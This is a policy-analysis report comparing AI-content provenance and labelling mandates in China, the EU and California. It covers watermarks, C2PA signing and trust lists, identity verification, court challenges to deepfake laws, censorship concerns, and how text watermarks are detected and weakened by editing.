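California's hosting-site rule, which starts in January, is the closest thing to a trial, and its weakness is technical. Researchers can put identifying patterns, called watermarks, into a model's parameters, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making such techniques more resistant to modification as an open problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the stability of these watermarks under fine-tuning, the extra training that many users give a downloaded model, as a subject for further research. It adds that tools for tracing models are often informative even though people can circumvent them.

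A hosting site also can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and users can switch to a site in another country. The rule would mainly reach small app makers, hobbyists and careless users. They probably make most unmarked content, but not the content meant to deceive.

China has done little of this so far. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that regulators removed 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, but only nine open-source datasets. Neither MLex nor the Hong Kong agency mentions any open-weight models. China can order a mini-program offline, so it could presumably also tell its model-hosting sites to refuse models without a built-in watermark.

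### Deterrence without complete detection

Defenders of the Chinese system can answer that it doesn't need to catch every video, just as speed cameras slow drivers down while covering only a small part of the road. OCPL describes the recurring campaigns as a reminder that the regulator is watching, and suggests that the realistic aim is to keep AI disinformation low enough that people still trust what they see.

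The logic is sound as far as it goes. Somebody who posts fakes for money will stop if

q × F > B

where q is the chance of punishment, F is what the punishment costs and B is what the fake earns. If a fake video brings in 1,000 yuan and the punishment costs the equivalent of 50,000, any chance above 2% is enough. A classifier that misses most forgeries could still support that level of risk, especially as viewers and fact-checkers tend to notice the fakes that spread furthest.

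A case from November 2026 closely resembles the earlier example of the bridge video. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that an internet user surnamed Ma used AI to fake a video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing and people fleeing in panic, to gain followers. The video spread and caused alarm, and police imposed criminal compulsory measures, which range from bail to arrest. No check at upload had kept the video from the public, but the police action may deter others from copying Ma.

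The case is weaker evidence for the labelling rules than it seems. The police published it as an example of rumour-mongering, and the report doesn't mention a missing label. A country with no provenance mandate could also prosecute someone for a false alarm that causes panic. Labelling may have helped investigators in other cases. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that metadata had cut the time needed to trace responsibility from an average of 72 hours to 12 in one cross-border investigation of fake news. That is a substantial advantage if it is typical, but it only applies when the forger has left the metadata in place.

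The campaign figures don't show that deterrence is working. Regulators removed about as many items in the second phase as in the first, and penalised nearly twice as many accounts. Offenders may have been undeterred, or regulators may have searched harder. The two phases also had different targets, which limits the comparison.

The risk to any one account also looks small. Platforms in Shanghai removed 1.74 million posts in about a month and penalised 4,200 accounts, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). Even if each penalised account had published 100 of those posts, about three-quarters of the posts would have come from accounts that were not penalised.

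Deterrence works best on people like Ma, who want followers and so need an account that lasts. It works much less well on someone who opens an account for a single video or posts from another country. It also depends on police finding the person behind the account, which is easier in China, where online services must verify users' identities, than in Europe or California.

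## Does enforcement require knowing who made the content?

To punish someone like Ma, the police have to connect an account with a person. But a regulator can test whether an AI company marks its images, or whether a platform shows the marks, without identifying any user. So whether a mandate needs identity infrastructure (systems that tie an account, a signature or a file to a verified person or organisation) depends mainly on whom it binds.

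### The tool, the organisation and the person

A provenance mark can identify the tool that made a file, the organisation that signed or distributed it, or the person behind it. A newspaper could publish a flood photograph whose record names the camera model and the newspaper but leaves out the photographer. The three main mandates ask for different things:

| What the mark identifies | EU | California | China |
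|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool or its provider | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Platform that distributes the file | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Person who made the file | Not required | Not required | Not in the mark, but in companies' records |

The EU Code, as quoted by IPTC, advises providers to leave privacy-sensitive information out of any extra metadata. If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, the Code encourages providers to store it separately from the AI notice. A platform could then discard a person's name and keep the notice. EU guidelines do call for AI agents to disclose the person they act for, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but that rule covers agents' dealings with people, not marks in files.

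California's SB 1000, as published on CalMatters, goes further and bars providers from requiring personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply" with the act for access to their AI systems or checking tools. Marking a picture requires no personal information, so a literal reading would stop a company from demanding an email address or a payment card. Legislators probably did not mean to ban paid subscriptions, but the provision has no exception for them.

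According to Morrison Foerster, the act also bars providers from keeping, selling or sharing personal information about people who check files, or personal information in those files, beyond what compliance strictly requires. Users who want a checking tool to show their own details must first see a warning that they cannot remove those details from copies already in circulation.

California's marks are not completely anonymous, however, because each contains a unique identifier. If a provider recorded which account received each identifier, it could trace a picture to an account, and a court could order it to do so. The act does not require providers to keep that record.

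### How China connects a file to a person

China's metadata includes the name of the AI service and a number for the item. If the metadata is intact, an investigator can use it with companies' records to trace a file to the AI service, then to an account, and finally to a person. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, services that let people post or send messages must verify users' real identities. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions apply this requirement to AI services and list several acceptable methods, including a mobile number, an identity card number and the national network identity service. A mobile number is enough because Chinese phone companies register numbers to identity documents.

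According to OCPL, a provider that supplies output without a visible label must keep a log for at least six months. The provider may then delete the log, so an investigator who finds the output a year later may be unable to trace it through the AI service.

The rules for the national network identity service took effect on 15 July 2025. A person registers once with the state, using an identity document, and receives a network number and a digital certificate. When they join a website through the service, the website normally receives confirmation that they are a real person, but not their name or identity number. The service is voluntary, and it reduces the personal data that a careless or hacked website can leak. But because the state runs it, officials could see which sites a person joins and shut them out of many sites at once by cancelling a single credential.

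For unmarked content, account registration is much more useful to the police than provenance marking. Stripping the metadata or using an open-weight model removes the link between the file and the AI service, but the platform can still identify the verified account that posted the file.

Registration may not change people's behaviour much, though. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007 to 2012. The Korea Communications Commission found that malicious comments fell by 0.9 percentage points in the first year, from 13.9% of the total. Malicious comments are different from deepfakes, and a state that prosecutes more often may deter more people. Stored personal details can also be stolen. In 2011, hackers took those of about 35 million people from one Korean internet company.

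Police in countries without registration can still investigate a particular fake. A court can order a platform to hand over an account's email address, payment records or IP address. This is slower and often fails against careful people, but it lets the state find a few suspects without registering everyone in advance.

### Who decides which signatures count

Verification tools treat a Content Credential as trusted only if the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list. Any organisation that issues certificates and follows C2PA's published policy can join the official list (C2PA, 2025).

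Scott Perry, who helped design the rules, said in a May 2025 talk that C2PA's steering committee is the system's governing authority and that a task force administers the conformance programme that assesses products (summarised in Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15*, 2025). The committee includes companies such as Google and Adobe, which make products that need certificates.

Before 2026, a developer could buy a certificate from any issuer and ask C2PA to add it to an interim trust list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. Issuers on the official list may now give certificates only to products that have passed the conformance programme, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says applicants to the programme must sign a legal agreement and document how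 their products create and protect their signing keys.

At launch, the programme relied on companies' own statements that they met the requirements. Perry said that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", although C2PA planned to add independent checks later. A product's certificate records which of two security levels it reached, but in February 2026 Young and colleagues pointed out that no guidance yet explained how that level should affect what viewers see.

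A small developer outside the programme can still sign files, but checking tools won't report the signatures as trusted. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the US privacy group World Privacy Forum, found that one early adopter displayed provenance information only if the issuer was on C2PA's list. Such a service would show viewers no provenance information from the small developer's product.

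Leo Grove, the head of the certificate issuer SSL.com, worries that cost will exclude small teams. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, he announces free one-year certificates at the lower security level. His company also sells a premium service, so it has a commercial interest in attracting these developers. The offer removes one cost, but developers still have to get through the conformance programme and its queue before they can use it.

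C2PA's trust list could also affect how California's platform rules work. The rules cover marks in a format that follows a widely adopted standard, and a record signed with a certificate the signer created can still follow that format. The law does not specify whether platforms must show such a record. If they must, a forger could get them to tell users that a fake came from a camera. If they can ignore every signer outside C2PA's list, that private coalition will largely decide whose marks the public sees.

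A shared list doesn't guarantee consistent results either. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that tools using the same version of the standard and the same trust lists should agree on whether a record is valid, but that C2PA's specifications don't ensure this. One platform could therefore accept a photographer's record that another rejects.

Watermarks can give even more power to one company. Many rely on a secret key, which the encoder uses to choose the hidden pattern and the detector uses to find it. Whoever holds the key can decide who may check files, how many they may check and how strong a signal counts as a match. The holder could also encode the user's account number in the pattern, which the user could not easily detect.

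### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon's problems with the Z6 III in 2025 show how hard it is to withdraw trust from a faulty product. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign images the camera had not taken. He made an AI picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign it. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI picture rather than a photograph of a screen.

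Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued since the late August launch. It told users that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of provenance. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because nobody could tell from the certificates whether a picture was a real photograph or had been made with the exploit.

The revocation did not immediately stop the fake from passing checks. C2PA's software could look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but the available checking tools left this feature off by default. When Horshack turned it on, his signed fakes failed. Cameras with certificates already installed could also keep signing new pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

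Nikon could revoke the certificates without knowing who had taken any of the pictures, but it needed the companies and volunteers who maintain checking tools to act on the revocation. An open standard has no central operator that can make them do so, whereas Google could update its own SynthID detector directly.

### Adding a person's name

Early versions of C2PA's standard allowed a record to identify the people involved in making a file. C2PA removed this feature in version 2.0, published in January 2024, partly to protect creators at risk. The following month, a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), formed to write an optional extension for people and organisations that want to name themselves.

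CAWG's identity assertion is a signed statement that a named person or organisation had a particular role in making a file. One way to create it uses a company called an identity claims aggregator:

1. The aggregator collects evidence of a photographer's identity from services such as social networks and identity-checking companies, and verifies it.
2. When the photographer makes a picture, the aggregator creates a credential for that particular file.
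3. The photographer's software adds the credential to the file's C2PA record.

The evidence can be a driving licence, membership of a professional body, a social media account or a digital wallet. A photographer can therefore use an established social media pseudonym instead of a legal name, though the aggregator may know both. Organisations have a simpler option, because IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers that lets a checker confirm a record came from a particular newsroom without learning which journalist took the picture.

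The World Privacy Forum accepts that some artists and publishers want this kind of credit, but worries that others could take the choice away from them. C2PA's specifications call for creators to opt in, but C2PA can't make every product respect this. In its own study of potential harms, C2PA warns that governments could issue signing certificates to all citizens, or require journalists to attach their identities to what they post online. It also warns that tools could follow the specification and still sell personal information.

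Removing a name later may not fully solve the problem. C2PA lets people redact some information, but the record must show that they did, and the label may reveal what kind of information they removed. A hostile official could treat a missing name as suspicious. Details about the camera can also identify someone who isn't named. An election specialist who tested the standard warned the World Privacy Forum that metadata can identify a specific smartphone and its owner.

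The World Privacy Forum finished its research in mid-2025, and most of these concerns are about what governments and companies could do rather than what they have done. None of the mandates compared here requires CAWG's extension. But once cameras, editing software and platforms all support it, a government could require names with a fairly short amendment, because companies would already have built the necessary system.

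### Lessons from phone calls and websites

The United States already has a mandate for signed origin information on phone calls. Scammers often make a false number appear on the recipient's screen. Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019 to deal with this, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to use a system known as STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks from 30 June 2021. The caller's phone company signs a statement about the call, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The statement has three possible levels:

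- A: the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number.
- B: it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number.
- C: it knows only where the call entered its network.

The signature identifies the phone company but doesn't name the caller. Companies need certificates from approved issuers, and an industry-run authority oversees the approvals. The FCC also created a registry in which phone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. Since September 2021, phone companies have had to refuse calls that come directly from a company not in the registry. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the registry, largely cutting them off from the US phone network.

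The signatures have helped less than hoped. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, reported that roughly 40% of calls arrived with a signature in 2024. Many calls pass through older equipment that cannot carry the signature, much as platforms' software discards metadata. Scammers can also get their calls signed, sometimes at level A, if a phone company accepts them as customers.

YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and there might have been more scam calls without the system. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls more than halved over the same period, though better blocking and prosecutions may explain much of the drop.

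The phone system supports the argument that a mandate can start with marking and later need control over distribution. The FCC gained much more leverage from the power to cut off a phone company than from signatures alone. But the FCC was trying to stop illegal calls, while California only wants large platforms to show where content came from, which it can check without cutting anyone off.

Web encryption spread differently. A website that encrypts its connection needs a certificate, and the visitor's browser accepts it only if the issuer is on a trusted list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the most important lists. No general law required websites to encrypt their pages, but the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in 2015, and Google's Chrome browser began marking unencrypted sites "Not secure" in 2018. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded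 over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 80% in 2020.

Most web certificates prove only that the applicant controls a web address, so a dissident or a scammer can get one without giving a name. C2PA's free certificates are much less open than those from Let's Encrypt, because each product must first pass an assessment. That extra step is reasonable, since a camera's signature is a claim about how a picture was made, while a basic web certificate only confirms control of an address.

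Browser makers have a lot of power over certificate issuers. In 2011, after hackers used the Dutch issuer DigiNotar to create false certificates for Google and other sites, browser makers stopped trusting it, and it went bankrupt within weeks. In 2019, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked a certificate that Kazakhstan's government had told citizens to install, which would have let officials read encrypted traffic. In that case a few private companies protected people from a state, but they could also exclude an honest issuer. States can also try to influence which issuers browsers trust. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from issuers that European governments have approved.

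Encryption also had an advantage over provenance because browsers, which handle every connection, could warn visitors about almost every unencrypted page. C2PA would need platforms to give similar warnings, but warning about every unsigned picture would currently be useless because almost no real photographs arrive with a signature.

### Accountability without names

Cryptography offers several ways to hold a signer responsible without publishing a name. The simplest is a pseudonymous signature. A photographer signs every picture with the same key, so viewers can judge each picture by the key's track record even if nobody knows who holds it. If one picture turns out to be fake, people can stop trusting that key. But the photographer can start again with a new one, and a single slip may reveal who took all the earlier pictures.

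Google took the opposite approach with the Pixel 10, which uses a new key and certificate for each photograph so that no one can link two pictures through their signatures. Viewers learn that a genuine Pixel signed the picture, but they can't follow a photographer's track record, and they have to trust Google, which issues the certificates.

*Privacy in Content-Oriented Networking* (2012), a paper on networks that sign all their data, warned that ordinary signatures make it easy for censors to pick out a particular publisher's work. It described two alternatives that hide the signer within a group. Suppose a press association wants its 500 members to sign pictures from a protest. With a group signature, each member has a secret key, and anyone can verify that some member signed a picture. In the usual design, only the association's manager can find out which one. The manager can expel a member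 who signs a fake, but the police could also force the manager to name an honest member.

A ring signature has no manager. The photographer combines their own secret key with the public keys of the other 499 members, and nobody can open the signature to find out who made it. This protects the photographer better, but a dishonest member can keep signing fakes without being caught, and each fake damages the reputation of all 500. The protection is also weaker when few members could have taken the picture. If only three members were in the town on the day of the protest, the photographer must be one of those three, not one of 500.

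Anonymous credentials are designed to let platforms ban offenders without identifying them. An issuer, perhaps a government or a bank, checks a person's identity and gives them a credential. The person can then prove to a platform that they hold a genuine credential without revealing which one. In some designs, the credential also produces a fixed pseudonym for each platform. Instagram could ban someone's pseudonym after repeated undeclared deepfakes, and the person could not return under a new one if the issuer allows only one credential per person. TikTok would see a different pseudonym, so the two companies couldn't use the pseudonyms to combine their records.

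Related methods can protect details within a provenance record. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates one for C2PA that proves a camera took a picture within a given distance of a public landmark without revealing the exact location. A witness could show that a picture came from a flooded town without disclosing which house they took it from. The system is a proof of concept and can prove only what the camera recorded, so it would not detect a false location recorded by the camera.

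All these methods still need somebody to make decisions. For anonymous credentials, someone has to choose the issuers, decide who is eligible and cancel stolen credentials. A government that controls the only issuer could deny a critic a credential without learning what the critic posts. Having several independent issuers would reduce that risk but make it harder to limit each person to one credential, so bans would be easier to evade.

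A forger can also post without a credential, and would lose little by doing so as long as platforms treat such posts normally. For anonymous credentials to enforce a provenance mandate effectively, platforms would have to refuse or restrict posts without them. People could keep their names private, but they would need an issuer's approval to reach a large audience.

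## Can an open society lawfully impose these duties?

Chinese platforms are unlikely to persuade a court to strike down the labelling rules. American and European platforms can challenge a law in courts that have the power to block it, and American platforms often do. A provenance mandate could require platforms to pass on a mark already in a file, to make uploaders declare their use of AI, or to detect and label AI content that arrives without a mark or declaration. Requiring platforms to pass on marks is probably lawful in both the United States and the EU, though a 1996 US statute puts that requirement at some risk. Compulsory declarations would be much easier to defend in Europe than in the United States. A general duty to detect AI content would probably fail in both places under current law.

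### Compelled facts, editing and anonymity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient when the government requires advertisers to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a government can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about what a business offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

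The Court limited that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state programmes that provided abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

Outside commercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that test to AB 587, a state law that required large platforms to report how they moderate certain kinds of lawful content. NetChoice, a trade group for platforms, called the law censorship "disguised as a transparency law" in *X Mounts Legal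 Challenge Against Yet Another California Law*.

Platforms have editorial rights too. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court indicated that choosing which posts to show in a feed, and in what order, is a form of expression. But it sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

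Since *Moody*, companies have found it harder to block a whole statute before it takes effect. Masnick (2026) reports that Florida's law was heading for trial in June 2026, five years after the same judge first found it unconstitutional. In March, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had not justified blocking an entire California law on children's online services, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the ruling, quotes the judges as saying that such challengers "must clear a high bar".

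Anonymous speech has separate protection. Margaret McIntyre handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and Ohio fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature. A law requiring marks to identify the maker of a political video would face the same objection, but a mark that identifies only a camera or an AI tool leaves the maker anonymous.

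### What happened to California's election deepfake laws

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an ordinary federal statute. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez blocked one of two California laws on election deepfakes because of Section 230. He struck down the other on constitutional grounds nine days later.

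| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Platforms with at least a million users in California | People and organisations that distribute election content |
| Main duty | Remove or label reported deceptive content within 72 hours | Do not distribute deceptive content, and put a disclaimer on satire |
| Who could sue | Candidates, officials and government lawyers | The government and anyone who received the content |
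| Ground for the ruling | Section 230 | Free speech and vagueness |

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) permanently bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble. Judge Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for the challengers by the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom, quotes his reasoning that "adding labels to posts is similar to editing posts". Because publishers edit, in his view a duty to label treats the platform as a publisher. He also thought compliance would be nearly impossible, because a platform could not know what each of at least 866 candidates in 2026 had or had not said.

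California appealed in September 2025. The state argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion over the content it covers, and so does not treat them as publishers. The state adds that platforms don't have to search proactively for such content. The challengers reply that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's discretion, and that platforms would have to look for copies of posts they had already removed. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* and a supporting brief from NetChoice (2026) ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling. Both deepfake laws were still blocked in June 2026, according to the California Legislature.

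In his second ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But AB 2839 covered fakes likely to harm a candidate and not those that might help one, which is viewpoint discrimination. California also had not shown that milder measures, such as fact-checking, defamation suits or a narrower ban on lies about when and where to vote, would fail. The satire disclaimer had to be so large that it would often fill the screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

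Montana's election deepfake law also failed in court in September 2026, when a federal judge held that it violates the First Amendment and ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking it (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

The free-speech rulings are not a great threat to provenance laws, because these laws apply equally to a campaign video and a holiday picture and do not depend on whether anyone is deceived. The Section 230 ruling is more worrying for California, because a label changes how a post appears, whatever its subject.

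### The three duties in US courts

Nobody appears to have challenged the AI Transparency Act in court. Its platform duties don't begin until January 2027, and platforms may be waiting to see how California enforces them. Legislators don't seem to have expected a lawsuit. The Senate Judiciary Committee predicted that AB 2655 would probably face a Section 230 challenge, but its July 2025 analysis of AB 853 mentions neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment.

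The nearest test is a case about another disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law. He concluded that it probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. But LawAI, a think tank, reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later.

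The judge applied an intermediate standard, stricter than *Zauderer* but more lenient than strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California wants the Ninth Circuit to apply a more lenient standard, because even the intermediate one would help companies sue over other disclosure laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for strong speech protections, also supports lenient review for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. A ruling for California would help it defend the marking duty on AI companies, which also concerns their own products. It would help less in defending the platforms' duties, because their notices describe other people's posts.

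**Passing on a mark.** California's best argument is that the platform only reports what a file's record contains. A notice that "this file's record names an AI tool" is factual even if somebody forged the record. A platform could reply that *Zauderer* covers only facts about a company's own services. Rumble says it doesn't label users' posts because it doesn't want to express a view about them.

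If a court applied strict scrutiny, platforms could argue that voluntary labelling is a milder alternative, since they labelled 61% of test uploads in September 2026 when no US law required it. California could answer that the platforms still deleted most of the metadata.

Section 230 is probably the greater risk. California could rely on *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's ban on processing bookings for unregistered holiday rentals. Rental sites could comply by checking each booking against the city's registry, without monitoring what hosts wrote in their listings. Platforms could read a standard mark in a similarly mechanical way. But the comparison is imperfect, because the mark is part of what the user uploaded and the notice appears next to the post. A ban on stripping marks might be easier to defend because it doesn't require the platform to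 say anything, though a platform could still argue that it limits editing.

Who sues first could also matter. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A platform that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case therefore can't appeal immediately. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and expensive cases. That burden would give California leverage if it sued a platform for penalties. A platform can avoid the problem by suing first, as X and Rumble did over AB 2655.

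Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle by putting the duty in a federal law, as the COPIED Act would partly do, but the First Amendment would still apply.

A state could probably require users to declare AI use in advertisements. An ordinary person who posts a political cartoon isn't selling anything, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the same requirement there. A tick-box is much less intrusive than AB 2839's disclaimer, but it still makes the cartoonist disclose something they might prefer to leave out. Punishing false answers would also be difficult. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A state would therefore have a much better case against someone who hid AI use to commit fraud than against someone who simply ticked the wrong box.

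The platform could also raise Section 230, because a rule that bars it from publishing a post until the user answers would control its decision to publish. Platforms can still ask voluntarily, as Meta now does for realistic AI content.

**Detecting and labelling suspected AI content.** The Ninth Circuit's test for Section 230 is whether a duty would make a platform monitor what other people post. A duty to run a classifier on every unmarked upload clearly would. The First Amendment argument for the duty is also weaker, because "suspected AI" is a guess rather than an established fact. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts, two-thirds of the classifier's flags were wrong.

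Human reviewers could not easily replace the classifier, even at a smaller company such as Rumble, which moderates by hand and receives about 12,000 hours of video a day.

### The three duties in Europe

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids any general obligation on platforms to monitor the information they store or actively seek signs of illegal activity, so a national government cannot order such monitoring. EU legislators could amend the article, but they would still have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to express and receive information. The Charter allows restrictions that are set out in law, necessary and proportionate, which gives judges more room than strict scrutiny does to weigh a small burden against a public benefit.

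The EU's Court of Justice has allowed some filtering duties and rejected others. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), it refused to let a Belgian music-rights society make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), it allowed courts to order Facebook to remove copies of a particular defamatory post, and near-identical versions that Facebook could find without making its own assessment of the content. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), it upheld a copyright rule that leads large platforms to filter uploads, but only because the rule had safeguards. The Court said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression.

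A duty to preserve marks would be the easiest to defend, because a platform can leave metadata in a file without inspecting anything. A duty to show marks would require software to check every upload, so a platform might invoke Article 8. But the software looks for one standard signal and leaves the post online, which is very different from the filter in *Scarlet Extended*. The Digital Services Act also lists deepfake labels among the measures very large platforms may take, so it evidently doesn't treat labelling in itself as unlawful monitoring.

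Article 26 of the same act is a direct precedent for declarations. It already requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising, and to show that declaration to viewers. The EU could add an option to declare AI content without making platforms inspect any content. A law forcing every private user to answer would restrict expression more, and would probably need the lighter treatment that the AI Act gives to art and satire. Even so, Europe has no equivalent of the US presumption against compelled statements.

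A duty to run a classifier on every unmarked upload looks like general monitoring. A label restricts speech less than removal does, but some lawful posts would be wrongly flagged. A narrower order would be safer, and under *Glawischnig-Piesczek* a court could probably make a platform find copies of one unlawful deepfake. The limits on monitoring may also be shifting. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court held that data protection law required an online marketplace to check for advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them. That reasoning might extend to sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, but it gives little support to checking every landscape image for signs of AI.

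### Could a provenance system become a censorship system?

Some critics would object to these duties even if every court upheld them. Once platforms inspect each upload for its origin, a later government could tell them to look for something else, or to block what they now only label. Defenders reply that platforms can read a standard mark without judging the content.

China's experience supports the critics. Its rules on synthetic content also require providers to keep to the "correct political direction". The country's largest short-video platforms went from labelling AI videos to refusing unlabelled ones within about nine months.

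In California, a law about deception gave officials a way to act against a video that mocked a politician, which is a smaller warning. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, one of the people who later sued, posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. He put "parody" in the title. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, Governor Gavin Newsom said the video "should be illegal" after Elon Musk reposted it, and signed AB 2655 within weeks. Under a duty to pass on marks, the video would stay online, with a notice naming the voice tool if the tool had marked it and the mark survived.

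The defenders' reply works well for that duty. Software that reads marks can find only what somebody has put in the file, so nobody can adjust it to find protest banners. But marks also identify tools and signers, so a government could order platforms to hide everything made with a banned AI tool, or everything signed by a newspaper it disliked, without requiring the software to judge any content. The protection therefore also depends on a legal limit on what platforms must do with the result, as in California, which requires only a notice.

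The reply also applies to declarations, as long as the platform only passes on the user's answer. If the law makes the platform check the answer, as India's does, the platform has to detect AI content.

The reply doesn't work for detection, because a classifier examines the picture itself. People have to choose its training examples, decide how suspicious a picture must look before it gets a label, and hear appeals from anyone who says the label is wrong. A platform could also use the same system to run a classifier that recognises protest signs or a politician's face.

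Large platforms already scan uploads for copyrighted music and known images of child abuse, so a provenance mandate may require less new technology than critics suggest, and rejecting one would not remove platforms' ability to inspect posts. But a legal duty to detect gives the state a reason to ask how a platform has set its classifier and to punish the platform for posts it misses. AB 2655 would have encouraged platforms to remove too much, because they could have been sued for leaving a post up but would have faced no penalty for wrongly taking one down.

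## What the tradeoff means for text, AI agents and private channels

Legislators wrote most provenance laws for pictures, sound and video on public platforms, where a file can carry a mark and a company can read it. Text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it. An AI agent can do harm without publishing any file, and the operator of an encrypted messaging service can't see what people send.

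### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a probability and uses a random number to pick one. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence or replace that random number.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains the best-known method. Before each token, software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, because the lists change at every step. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, then

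z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens, and z measures how far G is above what chance would produce. In Puccetti's example, a marked passage has 72 green tokens out of 100, so z is 4.4. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 185,000 passages. An unmarked passage has 51 green tokens out of 91, so z is 1.15. A detector with a threshold of 4 flags only the marked passage.

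Short passages are hard to detect because they contain few tokens to count. At the same 72%, a 50-token passage scores 3.1, below the threshold of 4. Editing weakens the signal by more than the share of words replaced, because each new word also changes the lists for the words after it. Suppose the lists depend on the previous four tokens, and an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A token still carries the signal only if it and the four before it are unchanged, which is true of about 24% of tokens (0.75⁵). A 200-token passage that scored 6.2 would then score about 1.5, and a passage edited this way would need nearly 1,500 tokens to reach 4. Translation replaces every word, so it normally removes the watermark completely.

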